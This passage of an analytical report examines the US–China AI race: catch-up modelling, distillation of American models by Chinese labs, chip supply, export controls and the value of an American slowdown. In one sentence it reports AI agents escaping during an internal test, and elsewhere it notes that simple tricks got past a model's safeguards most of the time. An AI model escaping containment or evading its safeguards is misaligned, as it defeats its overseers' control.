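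If the follower works at half the speed, perhaps because it has fewer chips, the gap in time grows as well, from three months to almost fifteen. This case is plausible, since the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But if the follower could steal each generation a month after the leader finished it, the gap would never exceed a month.

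The time needed to develop each generation of AI can't keep halving forever. Experiments need chips and take time to run, and good ideas may become harder to find. The more these limits slow the leader's later generations, the less a small head start grows.

So far, public measurements do not show the lead widening. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in hacking shrank from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in July 2026. The gap had broadly held by December. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed, and a follower can stay five months behind such a leader only by speeding up too. However, each month of the gap now represents more progress than it did before, and a growing lead might first appear in models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

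When scaling01 extrapolated the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but never did on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed labs to pull ahead where they can train directly on feedback from their users. It argues that the long-term contest depends more on economics than ability, because revenue funds the next round of investment.

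### What a few months are worth

If a decisive threshold exists and is close, a lead of a few months could be decisive. The United States could also use that lead to slow down for safety, but only once. A three-month halt in 2026 would use up the whole lead that Raschka measured, leaving companies no room to slow down when AI took over most of the research and the danger was greatest. On this view, the United States should save most of the lead for that stage. Even then, on the public measurements, the lead would be too short to allow the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for unless development continued at a reduced speed or China also slowed down.

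If there is no finish line, a lead of a few months is worth some revenue and a head start in preparing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to people who defend computer systems, and they found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 gave everyone comparable abilities about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits from the idea that its caution gave defenders valuable time, but finding the flaws first was clearly useful.

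Such a head start helps only if people install the repairs. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used repairs that had not yet reached Firefox's users to identify the underlying flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. On this view, losing the lead would be expensive and sometimes dangerous, but a country could recover because the new leader's models would be as easy to copy as the old leader's were.

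If the main danger is that nobody can control the AI, a lead is valuable only for the safety work the leader uses it to do. A longer lead could save lives by letting the leader be more careful, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but even a long lead adds no safety if the leader never slows down.

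## How far Chinese progress depends on American models

If Chinese labs advance partly by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. *America First*, a post by mtslive from the summer of 2026, suggested that slowing American models alone might therefore slow progress everywhere, without a treaty. The post calls this speculation, but some opponents of a pause have made claims that support it. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs for stealing American technology, and in September he said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Both claims may be true, but the more Chinese labs depend on copying, the less they would gain from an American pause.

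### How American work reaches Chinese labs

Politicians talk most about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four versions of it. The stronger model can write new training examples. It can reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which American companies usually hide but users can sometimes extract. It can clean up existing data by removing errors and duplicates. It can also score the weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning. This work happens in American data centres, so the Chinese lab uses less of its own scarce supply of chips.

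Distillation is also an ordinary part of AI development. Google uses it to make its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger ones. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

Labs also learn from published papers and open-weight models, which anyone can study. Secret methods leak too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told senators that such a secret may fit into a single sentence and that researchers often take it to their next employer (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology.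 In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage, largely over files about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. These cases show that outsiders can get such material, but they don't show how much Chinese labs have learned from it.

Finally, knowing that something is possible helps a lab build it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners achieved after the first had done it. If American labs paused, Chinese labs would still know what today's best models can do, but they would no longer see which approach works next.

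### The accusations and the replies

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in which the company accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

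The labs concentrated on Claude's strengths, which were programming, using tools and working as an agent. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind finished ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses and other account data, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers.

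Anthropic concluded that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The account data are good evidence that the extraction campaigns took place, but Anthropic did not measure how much they improved any lab's model. Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells the model that the labs were copying and advocates export controls, which look less effective if Chinese labs are catching up on their own.

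The White House made a similar accusation in April, in a memo that also said distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, and had switched between access methods to avoid detection. He published no evidence, and Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*.

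The timing makes it less likely that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks Fable probably came too late to affect K3 (Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Kratsios may still be right that Moonshot used distillation, even if he is wrong about Fable, because Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models.

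China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that the accusations "lack any actual evidence", and pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It added that many American companies distil Chinese models. At least one American company has done so. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that the programming start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent. But Moonshot gives its models away, so these companies did not need false accounts to use them.

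### What distillation can and cannot transfer

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. His team used only about 20 billion for supervised fine-tuning of its Olmo 3 model, a usual stage after pre-training in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. He thinks the data could have noticeably improved the Chinese models, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Yet Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models. This suggests that a lab can get close to the frontier without distilling Claude much, although DeepSeek may have used other American models, and Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected.

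Imitation is most useful when a lab is entering a field where it has few good examples, such as advanced physics problems. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so the lab needs its own chips, suitable problems and a reliable way to mark the answers. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the largest gains now come from this stage. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning, and this worked, though less efficiently. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils other models, so he has some interest in playing down the practice, but the R1 experiment is strong evidence that a lab can manage without distillation.

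Distillation can help with reinforcement learning indirectly. According to Anthropic, the labs also used Claude to write practice problems, and a strong model can grade work that a simple program can't. CNAS gives the example of translating a large program into another language without breaking any features. But Lambert argues that the best models are too expensive to use as graders on that scale and wouldn't improve the results much.

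How much of a model's ability distillation transfers depends on the skill and on the size of the new model. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers. R1 scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on graduate-level science questions. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% and 62%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Judging the smallest model by mathematics alone would greatly overstate how much of R1's ability it had gained.

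Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute. That would not make up for the whole American advantage, because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Distillation also doesn't provide the original model's weights, the code and methods behind it, or the chips to run a copy for customers. But the new model can surpass the original. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had trained it on Opus's outputs. A Chinese lab could likewise train a model on American models' answers, then use reinforcement learning to improve on them.

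Chinese labs distil American models partly because good training data is hard to buy in China. American companies pay firms such as Scale and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, found no comparable industry in China. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he argues that independent labs such as Moonshot therefore distil, while Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from their other businesses. He expects that losing the ability to distil would be a "temporary setback", since paying experts is much easier than building advanced chip-making machines.

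There is also a reasonable argument that Chinese progress depends on distillation. CNAS notes that it would be a strange mistake for capable companies in a very competitive market to distil American models if doing so were not worthwhile. But distillation is cheap compared with buying chips, so it could be worthwhile without being essential. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, goes further and argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind because labs repeatedly distil an American model and then release their own. A steady lag does suggest some connection between the two countries, but it could also arise if Chinese labs copied published methods, or if they did all their own research and happened to improve at the American rate.

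Kimi K3's pattern of strengths is just as ambiguous. The model was much weaker at mathematics and hacking than at programming, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) takes as a possible sign of distillation. But Moonshot might have spent its limited chips on skills that customers pay for. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that nobody outside the labs has.

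### Techniques from Chinese labs

Chinese labs have also made important advances. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has processed, making the model cheaper to run. It also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, so the developer doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each answer should be.

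Kimi K3 contains several of Moonshot's own ideas. One, Attention Residuals, lets the model reach the same performance with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Another, Kimi Delta Attention, gives the model a compact memory that forgets different kinds of information at different speeds. SemiAnalysis traces this design to two earlier published ones, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot did not get it from Claude's answers, because they don't show how Claude handles memory internally.

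American labs can use these inventions too, so they don't necessarily help China catch up. Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute will find better methods faster than the leaders, because testing a method takes chips. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't copy everything they need. Distillation most likely gives Chinese labs useful data and saves them some time, but leaves them to do most of the work of building a competitive model. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

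### A simple model of catching up

A simple model can show what different degrees of dependence would mean for a slowdown. It is this reference's own illustration, not a forecast. The leader normally gains one month of progress per month. The follower gains *a* by its own work and also learns from the leader. A larger gap leaves more to learn, so the second part is proportional to the gap *g*. If the gap has been steady at *G* months, the follower must have been gaining one month per month too, which means that

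follower's speed = a + (1 − a) × g/G

A follower with a = 1 copies nothing, and one with a = 0 copies everything. If the leader stops, the follower starts at full speed, because it still has *G* months of American progress to learn from. It then slows as the gap closes, and draws level after

G × ln(1/a)/(1 − a) months

If the leader only slows to speed *s*, the gap approaches G(s − a)/(1 − a), so the leader stays ahead permanently if *s* is greater than *a*. The table gives the results for a six-month lead.

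| Follower's own speed (a) | Draws level after a full American stop | Follower's lead after a two-year stop | Leader continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no copying) | 6 months | 18 months | Follower draws level after 12 months |
| 0.75 | 6.9 months | 12.8 months | Follower draws level after 16.6 months |
| 0.5 | 8.3 months | 7.8 months | Gap shrinks towards zero |
| 0.25 | 11.1 months | 3.2 months | Gap shrinks to 2 months |

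Even a follower that gets three quarters of its progress from the leader would catch up within a year of a full stop. With a three-month lead, catching up would take half as long. Dependence matters more once the follower has caught up, because it then has nobody to copy and moves at its own speed. By the end of a two-year stop, a fairly independent China (a = 0.75) would be more than a year ahead of the United States, while a very dependent one (a = 0.25) would be about three months ahead. American companies that resumed work could then copy the Chinese leader, especially if it released open-weight models.

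Nobody knows the real value of *a*, but Tadepalli's formula gives a rough guess. In the formula, the speed of software progress rises with the 0.45 power of research compute, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's research compute and equal labour would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. It would take nearly ten months to close a six-month gap. The formula is itself a guess, and it leaves out progress from larger training runs.

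Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip controls could together secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Under the model described above, stopping distillation could extend a six-month lead that far on its own only if it removed between half and three quarters of everything Chinese labs learn from American ones. Chinese labs could still learn from published research and leaks, so most of the increase would probably have to come from the chip controls.

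### Withheld models, faster research and automation

The model assumes that Chinese labs can learn from the best American system as soon as it exists, which is not true of unreleased models. If American companies delayed every release by three months without slowing development, Chinese labs would eventually settle three months further behind the best unreleased American models. The *America First* post aims for a similar outcome, with slower public progress and an undiminished American lead. Delaying releases would give people outside the companies more time to prepare, but it wouldn't make development safer. For example, it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping during an internal test.

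Chinese labs could also work harder once they had less to copy. They could pay experts for data, as Xu and Beren expect, or move researchers from distillation to new methods. If an American stop led them to raise their own speed from 0.5 to 0.75, and they kept learning from existing American models as before, they would close a six-month gap in 6.1 months instead of 8.3. scaling01 found that Chinese models had already improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. This might be due to distillation, the ease of following a known path, or tuning for well-known tests.

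Automated research could change the result in either direction. A Chinese lab can use an American model to write code and plan experiments without training on its answers, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs already do. An American pause in training would leave those models on sale, so Chinese labs could keep using them for research. But if American companies only slowed down and used better, unreleased models for their own research, they could learn things that Chinese labs couldn't copy. Epoch AI thinks automation could eventually widen the gap between labs with a lot of compute and labs with little, even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

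### What the United States could gain by slowing down alone

A complete American stop would gain several months before China drew level, or perhaps most of a year if China is very dependent on American models. It could not safely provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A slower pace has a better chance of doing so. Two years at half speed would provide one extra year for safety work, and a six-month American lead would survive if *a* were 0.5 or less, though less than a month of it would remain at 0.5. Chinese labs would also have reached a level of ability that had seemed dangerous enough to slow down for, perhaps with less safety work behind them.

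If China proved less dependent on American models than the US government had hoped, the government could speed up again, but it might not find out in time. After six months at half speed, a six-month American lead would have shrunk to 3.0 months if Chinese labs copied nothing and to 3.9 months if they copied a great deal. Current estimates of the lead vary by much more than this 0.9-month difference.

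## Whether China could outcompete the United States

China might overtake the United States even if American companies never slowed down. It could build the most capable models, win most of the world's users, or gain the most from using AI in its factories and armed forces. It could do any one of these without the others. Chinese labs could attract users with cheap models that are six months behind the best, and a country with the best model might be slow to use it. The United States leads in model capability mainly because it has far more compute.

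### Compute and chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment, which limits how much power the chips can use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips the buildings probably contain. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Their central estimate is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will match 141,000 H100s in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

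One site is weak evidence of a country's total compute, although Cottier and Bye found only two others in China that might match or slightly exceed it. Estimates of the national totals vary. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, and RAND's estimate that the American advantage in the most powerful clusters is as high as tenfold. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), they have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year, which is less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

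The gap in new chips is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusting for chip speed, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. Both countries have other suppliers, such as Alibaba and Cambricon in China and Google and Amazon in the United States.

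Huawei's main problem at the moment is memory. A fast AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory should become less scarce by then, but Huawei's processors would be further behind, because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the lithography machines that TSMC uses. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 100 million in 2028.

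Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but distant chips in the Huawei system share connections that can become congested. Huawei is also more competitive at running finished models than at training new ones. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the two companies may offer about the same memory speed per dollar, assuming Huawei charges about $20,000 for its best chip and Nvidia about $40,000.

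DeepSeek's experience shows why Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia. When it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts much of the blame for such problems on unstable, poorly documented software. It predicts that Chinese developers will choose Western chips when they can get them, but will train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they can't.

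Chinese companies may already have started using Chinese chips on a large scale. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and it would give DeepSeek about as much compute as Horinger has. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can now train large models, and the shortage of chips matters more than their quality.

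### Energy, talent and money

China generated about 32% of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this could help China narrow the gap, because a company with plenty of power can run more chips even if they are inefficient. But Chinese companies run out of chips long before they run out of electricity. The energy advantage will become important if China overcomes its chip shortage or if American data centres can't get enough power.

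The two countries are closer in talent than in any other input. Anthropic calls the researchers at Chinese labs world-class, even though it has an interest in portraying those labs as copyists, and the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot have invented support its assessment. But a shortage of chips could drive some of these researchers out of the field. Parekh reports that one researcher at a leading Chinese technology company said he and many of his colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training.

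The United States has much more private money. On 2 January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about 27% of Nvidia's value. The Chinese state makes up some of the difference. According to Hart, the government aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), with planned investment of $532 billion over five years. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, though over a longer period. The capacity target equals roughly 10 million H100s if the government counts operations in the usual way. That would be about twelve times China's capacity in mid-2025, but less than half the capacity Nvidia will produce this year.

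### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States protects its advantage in compute with export controls. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send China the most advanced AI chips or the tools for making them. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC can't supply these chips to Chinese customers from Taiwan without a licence.

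President Trump relaxed the controls for one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, he said approved Chinese companies could buy it, and in January 2026 the government began considering applications one by one, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips passed through the United States on their way to China, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them. Ten companies received approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

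Beijing then restricted the imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips have roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them without explanation.

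Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Smugglers bring in memory for Huawei's chips. But the most important route was to rent chips abroad, which was legal because the controls covered only their sale. Chinese companies could train models in data centres in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did so with their flagship models. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to Parekh's summary of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

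A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers later. Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips even if they have no Chinese customers, although companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

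The rule depends on sellers knowing who uses their chips. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary or spread its work over several unconnected data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't enforce its controls unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that some members of Congress want to pass the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop legally exported chips from being redirected to China.

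### Whether the controls slow China down or make it self-reliant

Statements from Chinese companies are good evidence that the controls work. An executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects this to become twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Tadepalli's formula gives a similar result. In it, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.45, so a lab's progress would halve if it lost nearly four-fifths of its research compute. A loss that large is plausible for a company that relied heavily on foreign data centres.

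Selling China more chips would therefore help it considerably. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. He called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would profit from the sales, but there is a serious argument for them. Engineers improve chips and software by watching demanding customers use them. When Chinese labs have to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults and help Huawei fix them, while Nvidia loses those customers. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, but says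 the process has barely begun.

The argument is weaker for the chips themselves. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for Chinese customers. Since Huawei already sells every chip it makes, American chips would take few sales from it. They would mostly add to China's total supply, and might leave Huawei with chips to export. The controls on chip-making machines also directly make self-reliance harder, whatever the United States decides about finished chips.

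China would probably pursue self-reliance in chips even without the export controls. Its large semiconductor programmes began years before them, and this autumn it kept out American chips that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell. The controls most likely slow China considerably for the next few years, but also speed up the improvement of its chip software. They are more likely to benefit the United States on balance if the most important advances in AI arrive before 2030, because China would then have to compete for them with too few chips.

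### China's many labs

The Chinese market has a larger number of serious competitors than the American one. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu can fund AI from their other businesses, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax depend much more on their models. The lead changes among several of these eight companies, so an American policy that held back one would leave others close to the frontier.

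The state encourages this rivalry. CSIS says that Chinese governments often subsidise a whole industry rather than a chosen company, and that 80% of the support is local, so companies compete for it. This can produce cheap and successful products, as it did with electric cars, but it also reduces profits. Total profits in the Chinese electric-car industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. AI labs need profits, or investors who expect them, to pay for the next model, so a price war could leave Chinese labs further behind OpenAI and Anthropic even if it benefited Chinese users.

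Releasing open weights suits a lab with few chips. Customers can run the model on their own computers, so the lab doesn't need hardware to serve them all. Foreign companies can also use it without sending their data to China. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chips already run some popular models, and that the move to domestic hardware may encourage labs to design models that need less compute. But a lab earns little from a model it gives away, and its Chinese competitors can study it too.

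In May, Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Moonshot has since published the weights of its strongest models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so at least one leading lab still thinks releasing its best work is worthwhile. If Moonshot stopped, foreign users would lose much of their reason to choose a Chinese model over an American one.

### The world's users

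Chinese models already lead by some measures, though they seem to be strongest among customers who want a cheap model or one that they can modify. Parekh notes that they processed more text this year than any other country's models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices and switch, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. American businesses in Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey hardly used DeepSeek.

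Some of those customers are large American companies, such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. According to CSIS, low prices could also win customers in developing countries, where companies might build their products around Chinese models and keep using them later. However, the price advantage is not permanent. Moonshot, for example, charges high prices for Kimi K3.

A country can also win users without earning much money from them or gaining much control over them. An American company that runs a free Chinese model on Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centre pays Nvidia and Amazon, and it can keep using the model even if Beijing objects. China would gain more influence if it also supplied the data centres. It would need chips to export, and Huawei currently has none to spare.

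### Factories and armed forces

China's government puts more emphasis on using AI than on having the best model. Its "AI+" initiative promotes the technology across the economy, and CSIS describes a strategy of building models for particular industries, which should pay off sooner than a general model at the frontier. Surveys disagree about whether China is ahead:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
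|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even on Microsoft's figures, China has more working-age users than the United States, about 150 million compared with 58 million, because its population is so much larger. None of these surveys measures how much people gain from the technology, so somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month may count as much as an engineer who uses one all day.

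China's advantage in manufacturing is clearer. In 2024 its factories had about 2 million robots in operation, compared with 394,000 in American factories. China has only about a quarter more robots per person, and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without any advanced AI. Still, a country with more robots, and more companies that know how to build and repair them, can more quickly start using a better AI model for controlling robots.

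The military value of a better model depends on the task. Anthropic says that China's military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government can deploy a new ability in "weeks, not years". That speed is plausible for hacking, where the model itself can carry out most of the task. For drones, a slightly worse model in a million aircraft may be more useful than the best model in ten thousand, so China could gain more from AI in a drone war than the United States, even if its labs stayed six months behind.

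### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two possible outcomes. In the one Anthropic prefers, the US government stops chip smuggling and prevents Chinese companies from using foreign data centres and distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. Most of the world uses American AI, which attracts more allies and gives Washington more leverage in negotiations with Beijing, including on safety.

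In the other scenario, the government leaves these routes open. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and military. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres in many developing countries. They can export their own chips because American chips meet much of the demand in China.

Anthropic's introduction warns of China "even overtaking America", yet in the detailed version of this second scenario, China gains its advantage by using AI more widely and never has the best model. That makes the scenario more believable, but it also means that a longer American lead in capability would not necessarily prevent it. Anthropic calls capability the most important part of the competition, partly because better models win more customers. Anthropic sells such models, and would profit from weaker Chinese competitors and from a government campaign to promote American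 AI abroad.

Events since May have moved towards the scenario Anthropic prefers. The US government has restricted remote access to chips, and since September OpenAI and Anthropic have acted much more aggressively against distillation. Parekh reports that researchers at DeepSeek privately estimated in October that the American lead could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. That is well below Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, although they made their estimate before the new chip restrictions.

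CSIS doubts that either country will win everything. Chinese companies raise money on American stock exchanges, American companies build on Chinese open-weight models, and each country has strengths that the other lacks. The United States could go on making the best models and chips while China led in manufacturing and cheap AI for poorer countries. The available evidence fits this forecast better than it fits either of Anthropic's scenarios. The forecast would be wrong if AI became so capable that the country with the best model could quickly take the lead in everything else.

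### What would put China ahead

Without an American slowdown, the quickest way for Chinese labs to build the best model would be to get millions of American chips. That would require both governments to allow it or enforcement to fail badly. A Chinese lab might also discover a method that made up for its shortage of compute. It would have to keep the method secret to hold a lasting lead, because American labs could use the same method with several times as many chips.

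A fall in American investment would do more lasting damage. CSIS notes that the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, excluding information-processing equipment and software, the category that covers data centres. It warns that investors could lose confidence in overvalued companies. Labs with huge spending commitments would then have to cut back, while the Chinese state could keep spending.

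China's chances improve in the 2030s. A contributor to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, gives the country "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, China might be able to make its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and American data centres might be running short of electricity. Only ASML has sold such machines so far, so this date is a guess.

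The table shows how a one-year American slowdown would affect each of these possibilities.

| How China could take the lead | Effect of a one-year American slowdown |
|---|---|
| It gets millions of American chips | None, as long as the controls stay in place |
| It finds a much more efficient method | Chinese labs get up to a year longer to find one before American models improve further |
| American investment falls | More likely, if the slowdown costs the labs customers or investors |
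| It solves its chip problem after 2030 | American models are up to a year less advanced when this happens |
| It uses AI more widely in industry | Very little, because existing American models stay on sale |

A slowdown would also let Chinese labs catch up just by continuing to work, and a one-year halt would be longer than most estimates of the American lead.

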